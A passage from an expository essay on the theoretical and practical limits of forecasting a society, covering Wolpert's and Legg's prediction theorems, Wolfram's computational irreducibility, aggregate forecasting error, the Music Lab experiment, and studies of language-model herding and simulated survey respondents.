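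### Wolpert's physical computers

In 2000 David Wolpert, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, replaced such examples with theorems. His 2017 paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* calls the earlier arguments of Popper and Donald MacKay "quite informal". MacKay had claimed that a prediction about someone's future cannot allow for the effect of that person's learning it, but some forecasts do come true after people have read them. Wolpert replied that the claim is false because engineers have a well-developed theory of control systems that allow for such effects.

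The theorems in Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* depend on broad definitions. Wolpert begins with all the complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. He defines a question as a set of possible answers and a rule that assigns one of them to each history. For example, the answer to "Will it be cloudy in Greenwich at noon tomorrow?" is yes in some histories and no in the others.

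A physical computer is anything whose input and output depend on the history of the universe, where the output consists of a question and an answer to it. The definition doesn't require chips or programs, so it includes a government department or a person with a notebook.

Under Wolpert's definition, a computer can predict something if, for each relevant question, some input guarantees a correct answer. This standard is generous, because a correct answer counts even if it is accidental, comes after the event, or is produced while the computer is working on the wrong question. The operators may even put the correct answer into the input. Wolpert proves that computers fail even this test, so they would also fail a stricter one.

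His first theorem limits which questions a computer can be asked, whether or not it could answer them. Suppose that two computers, A and B, can each receive every possible yes-or-no question about the other's output. If B can receive exactly three questions, it has at least three possible outputs, so there are at least 2³ = 8 yes-or-no questions about which of them will occur. A must therefore be able to receive at least eight questions. By the same reasoning, B must be able to receive at least 2⁸ = 256, but it can receive only three. The same contradiction arises from any starting number, so there is always some question about one computer's output that the other cannot receive.

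Wolpert avoids this by allowing questions only about the other computer's answer, not about which question it was answering. If B always answers yes or no, A then needs to handle just four questions: whether the answer is yes, whether it is no, whether it is either, and whether it is neither.

### Two computers that predict each other

The main theorem is that two computers cannot both predict each other if choosing an input (a question) for one does not limit the inputs available for the other.

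For the proof, the operators ask A, "Will B answer yes?" and ask B, "Will A answer no?" There are only four possible results:

| A's answer | B's answer | Is A right? | Is B right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |

In every row of the table, one computer is right and the other is wrong. The two therefore cannot both predict each other, because if they could, some inputs would guarantee that both were right.

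The proof doesn't depend on how A and B calculate, so it holds even for infinitely fast computers, computers with unlimited time, and computers that could solve problems no ordinary program can. It doesn't depend on chaos or quantum effects either, and it works in a small, finite, deterministic universe. It also holds if nothing passes between A and B after they receive their questions. Wolpert applies the result to people too, concluding that two scientists cannot both be infallible about the universe.

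The theorem allows A to predict B perfectly if B can't do the same for A. Wolpert gives examples, including chains in which one computer predicts another that predicts a third. He proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* that the last computer in such a chain can't predict the first, provided that all the computers' inputs can occur in any combination. If every pair in a set of computers meets this condition, at most one of them can predict all the others. Wolpert calls such a computer a "god computer". It might still have to predict the others one at a time, because the input that lets it predict one may prevent it from predicting another.

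A government probably can't own a god computer of its society, because if people can build a machine, they can presumably build a copy of it. The machine and its copy have the same abilities, and they can't both predict each other perfectly, so neither can predict the other perfectly.

### Questions that look ordinary

A machine with no copy and no rival would still have to predict itself. Wolpert proves that "No physical computer is predictable to itself". His proof uses the yes-or-no machine again. Suppose a computer is asked whether its own answer will be no. If it answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct answer was yes. No input can therefore guarantee that the computer answers this question correctly.

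The limit remains even if we add more machines to handle the questions the first cannot answer correctly, and an overseer to decide which machine should answer. Wolpert points out that the whole collection is itself a computer by his definition, so there is some question it cannot answer correctly either.

A question can be impossible for a forecaster to answer correctly even if it doesn't mention the forecaster. Suppose someone asks a forecaster a yes-or-no question at ten o'clock, it answers at eleven, and by noon its answer has left traces in memory chips and on news sites. In a deterministic world, no state at noon could then follow from both a "yes" and a "no". The question could therefore be whether the world at noon will be in one of the states that follow from a "no". This is equivalent to asking whether the forecaster will answer "no", so either answer would be wrong.

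In a society, a question about a forecaster's own prediction can sound ordinary. If a rival firm always sells when the forecaster predicts it will buy, and buys when the forecaster predicts it will sell, then asking what the firm will do next amounts to asking what the forecaster will predict.

In 2000 Wolpert wrote that, "loosely speaking", Laplace was wrong, because even a clockwork universe could not contain someone who reliably predicted all of it. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he said only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The more cautious wording is better, because the theorems apply only to forecasters inside the universe they predict, and Laplace's intelligence is outside it.

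### Two recent papers

Two papers, one from December 2025 and one from July 2026, propose further limits on prediction. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) asks whether a machine can work out its own forecast horizon. Ganguly argues that, for a chaotic system, the machine would have to check whether its error ever passes a set limit, from every possible starting point and over unlimited time. This check resembles Turing's problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, so no machine could do it for every system.

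The paper only sketches a proof, mentioning the link with Turing's problem without constructing it in detail. Ganguly claims to connect known results in logic and chaos theory, not to add new ones. Even a complete proof would rule out only a method that works for every system. A weather service could still estimate its own horizon by comparing its old forecasts with the weather that followed, and an election forecaster could do the same with election results.

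The July 2026 paper, *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026), is more ambitious but does not succeed. It describes an endless list of machines, each of which answers yes or no to every string in a finite set. From each machine's answers, Altman defines a further set of strings. The theorem is that no single procedure can determine all these further sets. Altman uses it to argue that P does not equal NP, which would mean that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

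A simple procedure contradicts the theorem. One can run any machine on the list on every string in its finite set and read off the further set from the answers. This may take a very long time, but it always stops, because Altman assumes that every machine on the list stops. Altman mistakenly applies a theorem about lists of all programs, including those that never stop, to a list on which every machine stops. The paper therefore establishes no new limit on prediction, and its argument about P and NP also fails.

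### How often a predictor has to be wrong

The sound results, including Wolpert's theorems, rule out a predictor that can answer every question about the world it belongs to and is never wrong. They allow for a predictor that is never wrong about a narrower range of questions, and for one that answers a wide range and is usually right.

How often A and B can predict each other correctly depends on how often they get questions that they can't both answer correctly. Suppose that in each round the operators ask each of them either "Will the other answer yes?" or "Will the other answer no?" When both get the same question, they can both be right by giving the same answer to the "yes" question or different answers to the "no" question. When they get different questions, exactly one of them is wrong, as in the table.

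If separate coin tosses choose the two questions, A and B get different questions half the time. Over four typical rounds they give eight answers, at least two of them wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A could be right every time, but then B would do no better than guessing. Wolpert proves a limit of this kind on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. With even odds and independent choices, the product of the two scores cannot exceed 1/4. Two computers that are each right 75% of the time score 1/2 each, which reaches this limit.

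Both computers can be more accurate if the awkward combinations are rare. Suppose both get the question about yes in 94% of rounds, and each of the other three combinations comes up in 2% of rounds. Then A and B each need to be wrong in only 2% of rounds. Wolpert shows that if the other combinations are rare enough, two computers can predict each other with an accuracy as close to perfect as anyone likes. His proof establishes that such a world is possible without showing how to design the computers, but it means that little of the main theorem still holds if occasional errors are acceptable.

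A forecaster of a society may therefore make few errors of this kind if its answers rarely affect what it predicts, but it will make more if many people watch its answers and have a reason to defy them. In practice, people are also easier to predict than they could be. Aaronson once wrote a program that invited people to press the keys G and H in any order and guessed which they would press next. It used only crude patterns, such as whether G or H had more often followed the sequence GGGH, and it was right about 70% of the time.

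Imperfect self-prediction can be useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a mathematical framework for AI agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings. Such an agent can treat its own likely behaviour as evidence about other agents, since they may resemble it. A company could similarly try to predict a rival by asking what it would do in the rival's position, even if it were not certain of its own next move.

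These limits don't grow with computing power. No machine, however fast, can correctly answer yes or no when asked whether it will answer no. Wolpert's theorems therefore don't support the complexity argument's premise that the work of forecasting a society grows at least as fast as its computing power. That premise needs a quantitative argument, including how much larger and faster than the rest of society a forecaster would have to be.

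## How large and how fast a forecaster must be

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology, Hayek claimed that anything that sorts objects into classes must have "a structure of a higher degree of complexity" than the objects. He regarded explaining as a form of sorting, so he concluded that a brain can never fully explain itself or any equally complex brain. Lewis (2017), in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, calls this a computational argument and says Hayek had already made the claim in 1943. If it also holds for forecasters, a machine that forecasts a society must be more complex than the society, and must keep growing as everyone else's machines improve.

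### Hayek's sorting machine

Hayek supported the claim by counting. If a machine sorts parcels by 20 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a parcel is heavy and whether it is fragile, then 20 answers completely describe any one parcel. But the machine has to react differently to each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers. Hayek measured a parcel's complexity by the number of its properties and the machine's by the number of its different reactions, so by his measure the machine is far more complex.

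That gap comes from using two different measures. A row of 20 on/off switches also has 1,048,576 settings, so a machine with 20 sensors and 20 switches can give every kind of parcel its own setting. If we count switches for the machine and properties for the parcel, the two are about equally complex.

Hayek also gave the example of a calculator that can't show any number above 999,999,999. Half a billion pairs of numbers add up to that number alone, so the calculator can't show how many different calculations it can do. If we count only additions of two different numbers, the total is about 250,000,000,000,000,000, which would fit on a display twice as wide. But the wider calculator couldn't show its own total. Hayek's examples therefore suggest a limit on what a device can work out about itself, but they don't show that it must be much more complex than the other things it is used to study.

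Hayek conceded that a more complex brain might explain a human one, and that people might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do. He sometimes linked his claim to Gödel's theorems, but *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism* (Van Den Hauwe, 2011) concludes that the link is only an analogy or metaphor.

### Legg's theorem

A fair comparison between a forecaster and what it forecasts needs a single measure for both. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, works because a forecaster can itself be a program. It also applies to endless sequences such as 010101..., which a very short program can produce. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

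In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg used this measure to work out how large a predictor must be. The predictor receives the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. It then receives the true digit and predicts the one after that. It has unlimited time and memory. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any such predictor, a diagonal argument produces a sequence that defeats it, in which each digit is the opposite of the one it predicts. Take a predictor that chooses whichever digit has come up more often so far, and chooses 0 if there is a tie:

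| Digits so far | Prediction | Next digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence 10101... is easy to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A slightly better predictor finds the previous occurrence of the latest digit and predicts the digit that followed it, or 0 if the latest digit is new. It learns 10101... after two mistakes. The sequence that makes it wrong every time begins 110110011001, and after the first three digits it repeats 1100. If a predictor can learn every repeating pattern, the sequence that makes it wrong every time never settles into a repeating pattern.

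The defeating sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it using a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor's shortest program is 1,000 digits long and the instruction adds 50, the defeating sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least *n*, minus a fixed amount like the 50 here.

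Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly larger than *n* is enough. It runs every program of up to *n* digits and copies one whose output has matched the sequence so far. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce another digit. Turing's result rules out a general method for identifying them, so the designer has to build in the number of programs that don't get stuck. If *n* is 1,000, writing down that number takes about 1,020 digits, and the rest of the predictor stays the same size whatever *n* is.

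Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to choose each digit and output the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

### How close this comes to the complexity argument

Legg's theorem is probably the closest mathematical result to the complexity argument. In both, a forecaster must be more complex to predict a wider range of complex behaviour, and a better forecaster makes possible behaviour that is harder to predict, because other people can use a copy of it to decide what to do. Legg points out that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, since reversing a predicted digit takes almost no time. A predictor that can predict everything a computer of a given speed might produce therefore needs roughly as much computing power as that computer.

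But the theorem proves only that each predictor fails on some sequence, not that such sequences are common, and nobody designed society to defeat a particular predictor. People deciding when to marry or what to eat don't usually look up a forecast and do the opposite. Many complex sequences are also easy to predict. If a sequence repeats the same million random digits forever, its complexity is about a million, but a very small program can learn it by waiting for the digits to repeat. A society can also gain computing power without becoming more complex in Legg's sense, since a thousand times as many processors might all run the same programs.

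Legg also proves that only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a large predictor. One small predictor will eventually learn every sequence for which some program produces each digit, from some point on, in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the digit's position. That allows about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth digit, and the limit doubles with each later digit, so it covers practically any sequence that real computers could produce. But after seeing a hundred digits, this predictor may need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one, because it tries every program of up to a hundred digits. Speed is therefore a bigger obstacle than size for a forecaster of a society.

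### Processes without a shortcut

A forecaster can save time if the process it is forecasting has a shortcut. In a 2003 interview, *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave the example of using a formula to find the Earth's position a million years from now without following each orbit. This works at least for an idealised planet.

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), had argued that many processes have no such formula. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through almost as many steps as the process itself. Many of his examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In one called Rule 30, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. If a cell or its right-hand neighbour holds a 1, the cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. Otherwise it copies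 its left-hand neighbour. Starting from a single 1, with zeros on both sides, the pattern grows like this:

| Step | Cells | Middle cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

Further down, the middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. Unlike with chaos, the difficulty isn't a lack of data, because anyone can know the rule and the starting row exactly. Finding the middle cell at step one million by running the rule takes about a trillion updates.

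A single rule can perform several steps at once, but according to Wolfram Science, the book's website, the new rule is more complicated and may not save any work. Rule 30 has to cover the eight combinations of three cells, while a rule that jumps ten steps has to cover all 2,097,152 combinations of 21 cells.

Some processes provably have no general shortcut. An ordinary programmable computer is universal, meaning that with enough memory it can imitate any other computer. Wolfram argues that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system, because the universal system could imitate the faster one, which would then have to outrun itself. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more exact result in 1965, that however much time a computer has, enough extra time would let it solve some problems that no program could solve in the original time.

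Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence states that almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication. He infers that most such systems are irreducible, because a forecaster's computations can't be more sophisticated than theirs. But nobody has proved the principle, and mathematicians don't know whether even Rule 30 is irreducible.

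In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the middle column of Rule 30's pattern. One is whether the column ever starts to repeat, which it doesn't do in the first billion steps. Another is whether finding its *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps of work. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) cites a proof that at most one column can end up repeating, but nobody knew whether any column does. Two papers from September 2026, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, describe the pattern in new ways but leave the question about work open. Even if at least about *n* steps are always necessary, there could still be a large shortcut, because running the rule for a billion steps takes about 10¹⁸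 updates and the proposed minimum is only about 10⁹ steps of work.

Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues apply Wolfram's idea of irreducibility to forests and societies in *More complex complexity*. A forest is very hard to predict in detail without letting it grow, because each tree shades and seeds the ground around it. They think societies are even harder to predict, because people notice new possibilities and act on them, as when the internet led to social networking sites. They don't prove this, and part of the difficulty they describe is Popper's problem of predicting inventions, which is separate from irreducibility.

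A forecaster can predict an irreducible process by computing it faster than the process runs. If a shop's computer takes a day to do an irreducible calculation, a machine a thousand times as fast can do it in about a minute and a half. But when each step depends on the one before, the forecaster needs faster processors, not just more of them.

### Simulating a society from inside

A machine can outrun a shop's computer, but it can't outrun the whole society it belongs to by simulating everything. Suppose that the machine has a share *s* of the society's total computing power *C*, and that simulating one operation takes at least one operation. Let *v* be the speed of the simulation compared with real time, so that at *v* = 2 it covers two years in one. A complete simulation of the society's computing, including the machine's own, then needs at least *vC* operations per second, but the machine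 has only *sC*. Therefore

*v* ≤ *s*

Because *s* is less than 1, the simulation always runs slower than the society. A machine with a tenth of the society's computing power takes at least ten years to simulate one year. The formula no longer contains *C*, so a thousandfold increase in everyone's computing power wouldn't help. This is the case where β is 1 in the earlier model of the complexity argument. The complexity argument is therefore right about complete simulation.

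The machine can go faster if it leaves itself out of the simulation. It then has only (1 − *s*)*C* to simulate, so its speed can reach *s*/(1 − *s*), which is more than 1 if the machine has over half of all the computing power. To simulate thirty years of everyone else's computing in one year, it would need thirty times as much computing power as everyone else combined, or about 97% of the total. Its results could be wrong if people respond to them, because the simulation omits its output.

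These limits assume that the machine has no shortcut through the computing it simulates. It may have one for particular tasks, but it can't have one for all of its own work. If it could always get the results of two hours' work in one hour, it could use the same method on that hour's work and finish in half an hour, then in a quarter of an hour, and so on until every calculation took almost no time. Wolfram makes this point about a system that would have to run faster than itself.

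Memory is another obstacle, much like the one Popper saw for a machine that records its own state. A forecasting machine must store its own exact state and that of everything else, which won't fit in its memory unless much of the description is repetitive enough to compress. Hayek saw a similar regress in any full explanation of how our minds picture the world, because the explanation would have to include a picture of the picture, and so on without end. Including atoms in the description would make the task even harder, because a memory chip uses many atoms to store a single digit.

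A machine can avoid part of this problem by making its own future simple. It could run one simulation, publish the result and switch itself off for thirty years, so its operators would know what it was going to do. It could also save work in simulating everyone else. If a million shops run the same ordering program on the same prices, the machine has to simulate the program only once. And many forecasts, such as those of population, don't need a complete simulation.

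## When a rough description is enough

A forecaster that can leave out most of the detail may not need to match everyone else's computing power. In a comment on Tabarrok's post at Marginal Revolution, Alistair wrote that "I don't need to be as smart as you" to work out what you would like for lunch. He thought a planning AI might likewise model the decisions of millions of equally powerful AIs if it modelled them at a low resolution. If he is right, the complexity argument fails at its third premise, because the work of forecasting a society need not grow with its computing power.

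Alistair added the condition that something must pull the AIs' choices together, at least most of the time. Sure replied that often nothing does, because many situations have several equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and from a rough model of their interests we can predict that they will agree on a side, but not which one. Sure's example of copper and silver showed that a difference too small to appear in the rough model can also lead everyone to make the same choice.

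Sure also argued that computing power is useful partly because it lets people exploit details that rough models miss. In the board game Puerto Rico, each player's choices are easy to describe roughly, but Sure knew of no program with a rough model that could beat the programs with detailed ones. This is a good argument about winning but a weaker one about forecasting, because someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still predict that it will beat them.

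Alistair conceded that predicting the strategic choices of equally powerful AIs might be impossible, and relied instead on the planner's power to give orders. Most forecasters can't give orders, but they can forecast the AIs' total effect without predicting their individual choices.

### Why totals are easier than individuals

Suppose a canteen offers soup and salad, and each of *N* customers has an even chance of choosing soup, whatever the others do. The best forecast is that *N*/2 of them will choose soup. Each choice has a variance (the average squared distance from its expected value) of 1/4. The variances of independent choices add up, so the total number of soups has a variance of *N*/4. The square root of this, √*N*/2, is the standard deviation, which measures the typical error. As a fraction of the forecast, the typical error is

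(√*N*/2) / (*N*/2) = 1/√*N*

For 100 customers, the forecast is 50 soups and the typical error is 5, or 10%. For 1,000,000 customers, the forecast is 500,000 soups and the typical error is 500, or 0.1%. The second forecast is a hundred times as accurate and takes no more work. It would be just as accurate if the customers used supercomputers to decide, as long as the chance of soup stayed even and the choices stayed independent. β would be zero for this forecast in the earlier model of the complexity argument.

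A large population averages out only random errors, though. If the true chance of soup is 52%, a forecaster who assumes 50% will underestimate the total by about 20,000 soups, which is forty times the typical random error.

The choices may also depend on one another. Suppose that a tenth of the million customers ask the same AI model what to eat, and it gives them all the same answer, with soup and salad equally likely. The other 900,000 customers still add a typical error of less than 500 soups. But the model's answer determines 100,000 orders at once, so the forecast will be about 50,000 soups too high or too low. That is an error of 10%, the same as the typical error for a hundred customers who choose independently.

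Imitation, fashion and shared news can all have this effect. Let ρ be the average correlation between two customers' choices, which is 0 if the choices are independent and 1 if they always match. The typical error, as a fraction of the forecast, is then

√(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ)

In the canteen, ρ is about 0.01, because both members of a random pair use the AI model about 1% of the time. Even such a small correlation stops the error from shrinking:

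| Customers | Typical error if choices are independent | Typical error if ρ is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A shared model can also make forecasting easier, as with the million shops that run one ordering program. A forecaster who can query the model learns 100,000 orders from one output. This works less well if the output depends on something the forecaster can't see, such as which dish has sold better so far that morning.

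### Copying other people's choices

People also look at what has sold well, and an experiment called Music Lab measured how this affects a market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the researchers could compare eight separate runs of the same market.

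They did this twice, first with 7,149 people and then with 7,192. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. Each world had about 700 visitors, and the independent group in each experiment had about 1,400.

A song's share of the downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so the quality of the songs and the tastes of the audience did not determine the outcome by themselves. The differences between worlds were largest in the second experiment, where popular songs were easier to find. The best songs, judged by their downloads in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

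The experiment by Salganik and colleagues shows that a rough description wasn't enough to predict the hits. A forecaster who knew the songs and the audience well still couldn't have said which world would produce which hit. But the worlds had different visitors, who arrived in a different order, and a forecaster who knew each visitor's tastes and time of arrival might have predicted each chart. Salganik and colleagues therefore went a little too far in concluding that there are limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has".

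The uncertainty was greatest at the start. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) presents methods that used the Music Lab data to pick the winning songs very soon after downloads began. Later work suggests that popularity counts were only part of the cause. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes one study in which an item's position had twice the effect of social influence, and another experiment, in a supervised computer lab, in which social influence had no effect. But position can't explain the first Music Lab experiment, because each visitor saw the songs in a different random order.

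With more computing power, AI agents may make more of these choices. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They gave each of 168,480 simulated listeners an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each listener chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. All the listeners in a world ran on the same model.

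When the agents chose independently, the totals hardly varied, slightly less than they did among humans. When the agents saw earlier recommendations, the totals varied much more. By one standard measure of the gap between two distributions, seeing recommendations moved the results about nine times as far from the independent results as it did among humans when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did.

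In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, the second half of the human listeners' downloads matched the independent group's preferences better than the first half did. The AI agents did not show this improvement on average when popular songs came first.

Hashemi and colleagues consider their comparison with humans rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music and always chose four songs. The comparison between models is more reliable, and it showed that more capable models generally copied less. GPT-5 came close to the human result when popular songs appeared first. Computing power could therefore make totals harder to forecast if people let many copies of a cheap model choose for them, but less so if they use better models. The researchers warn that harder tasks and social pressure could make the better models copy more.

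### Predicting the pattern

In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group. A forecaster who understood imitation could have predicted that a few songs would take an unusually large share, without knowing which ones.

Hayek called this "pattern prediction". In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared it to predicting a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find out all of that, but a person who knows the rules can still say what kind of play to expect. Such predictions can still be proved false. Hayek pointed out elsewhere that it would count against the theory of evolution if horses began to give birth to winged foals.

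Researchers often look for patterns with agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow rules and respond to one another. One group used such a model to compare the prospects of three sizes of Scottish cattle farm under four versions of Brexit. Modellers are cautious about calling the results predictions. Gary Polhill, who works on these models at the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, had to cancel a competition to predict the 2018 Swedish election.

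Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, disagree with the many modellers who blame this difficulty on the complexity of societies. They argue that a prediction is useless if it makes every outcome equally likely, but can be useful if it rules out even one outcome that somebody cares about. Complex systems are path-dependent, meaning that early events affect what can happen later. Polhill and colleagues point out that this does not make prediction hopeless, because each step also rules out some outcomes. Music Lab fits their view, because early downloads made the charts differ between worlds but also let forecasters pick the winners soon afterwards.

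A problem that merely takes too long to solve is different from one that no program could solve. There are only 256 rules of the same simple kind as Wolfram's Rule 30, so a forecaster could test every one against the data. For richer models, the number of possible rules grows exponentially, which makes the search impractical but not impossible in Turing's sense.

Polhill and colleagues worry more about "wickedness", meaning that a system's own activity changes its rules and creates new kinds of things. A modeller can't include what nobody has thought of yet, such as the discoveries that Popper thought unpredictable. They conclude that in such systems prediction is futile "beyond the immediately short term". That seems too strong for totals such as the number of seventy-year-olds, which barely depend on what people invent. It is more convincing for the list of a country's largest companies.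 Extra computing power would make this problem worse if it led to new kinds of firms, products and software agents faster than modellers could add them.

### Simulated people

An agent-based model also needs rules for how people behave, and modellers have usually had to write these by hand. A researcher can instead describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would.

The best-known attempt began with two-hour interviews of 1,052 American adults, conducted by an AI voice interviewer. When the study appeared in 2024, its headline result was that simulated people matched the real people's answers to a large national survey 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses a much newer model,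 Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the simple baselines that a reader needs to judge the result:

| How the survey answer was predicted | Answers correct |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model told only age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
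| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given only a few facts about each person was hardly more accurate than predicting the same answer for everybody. Adding the interview and other survey answers closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. But the extra information didn't help the model predict what people did in games with real money, where it was no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everyone. The model also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five.

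*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. The researchers built simulated copies of individuals from their answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their copies 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's response and the copy's was only about 0.20. The copies were not significantly more accurate than simulations given just 14 demographic facts.

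Errors about individuals may not matter if they cancel out in the total, but many of these didn't. The copies' average answer typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error from surveying about ten real people. Making more copies wouldn't help much, because they all run on the same model and share its mistakes, like the canteen customers who take the same advice. *S²-MAS* (2026) presents 500 million simulated people, but averaging over a population of that size removes only the errors that its members don't share.

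Models can predict some totals well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Most of the models came close to the real distribution of answers for the whole population when asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. But when predicting an individual's answer, no model beat a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. On the international questions, every model was at least 11 percentage points worse than the table.

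The models' answers also stereotyped people. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in one model's answers they explained about 67%. A forecaster who used such a model might predict a policy's overall support correctly but badly misjudge how the policy would divide the country. Larger models did not stereotype less, although Park and colleagues found that giving models people's interviews and survey answers roughly halved several such distortions.

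Newer systems do better on groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one, small enough to run on a laptop, that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. This is a meaningful improvement over a good baseline, but the test used kinds of survey the system had seen in training.

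An election is a harder test because the model can't have trained on the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* simulated 1,000 voters for each of 14 competitive American Senate races and asked a version of GPT-6 how each would vote. It fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with averages of real polls from the same day. Measured against preliminary results, the forecasts missed the gap between the two main parties by an average of 8.3 percentage points and the poll averages missed it by 6.4, with large misses given extra weight in both figures. The forecasts had the right winner in nine of the 14 races, and the polls did in ten.

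Verasight had a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, but its figures illustrate the problem of shared errors. Independent mistakes by the 1,000 simulated voters in each state would typically have moved the gap by only about three points, but the forecasts leaned towards the Republicans by 5.7 points on average. The polls leaned the same way, by 3.8 points, so real samples can share errors too.

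*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites evidence that the direction of a model's bias changes unpredictably from one topic to another, so a forecaster can't measure the bias on one topic and subtract it on the next. Errors in the size of group differences also vary. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated these differences, but they were too small among the simulated Senate voters. For now, a forecaster needs to check a simulated population against real people's answers, which aren't available for questions about a future nobody has lived through.

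### When more computing power does little harm

A rough forecast is safest when it depends on limits that computing power can't easily change. If a canteen has 200 seats and one sitting, it will serve at most 200 people at its tables, whatever software they use. The number of homes in a city limits how many households can live there next month. These limits have to last for the whole period of the forecast. The canteen's seats no longer limit its sales if it starts delivering, and a city can build more homes in ten years than in a month.

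The errors must also be largely independent, and having many AI agents does not ensure that they are. Suppose the canteen's million customers now each take advice from one of ten equally popular models, and each model recommends one dish to all its users, independently of the other nine. The typical error is then 1/√10, or about 32%, the same as for ten customers deciding for themselves. Running a thousand times as many agents on the same ten models would not change the error. A forecaster who can query the models can do much better, but only if they give the forecaster the same recommendations they give everyone else.

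Finally, the society must not be close to a tipping point, where a small change has a large effect. In a 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. But if the person who needs one other needed two instead, the first person would start and nobody would follow.

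The average number of others that people need before they join in has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot has shrunk from a hundred people to one. No survey would detect the difference. A forecaster who understood the crowd could still say that the riot would probably be either very large or very small, which is a useful pattern prediction for a police chief. But the forecaster couldn't tell which, even with a thousand times as much computing power, without almost perfect knowledge of the people in the square. A rumour about the size of the crowd or a published forecast could also change the outcome.

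## Forecasts that change what they forecast

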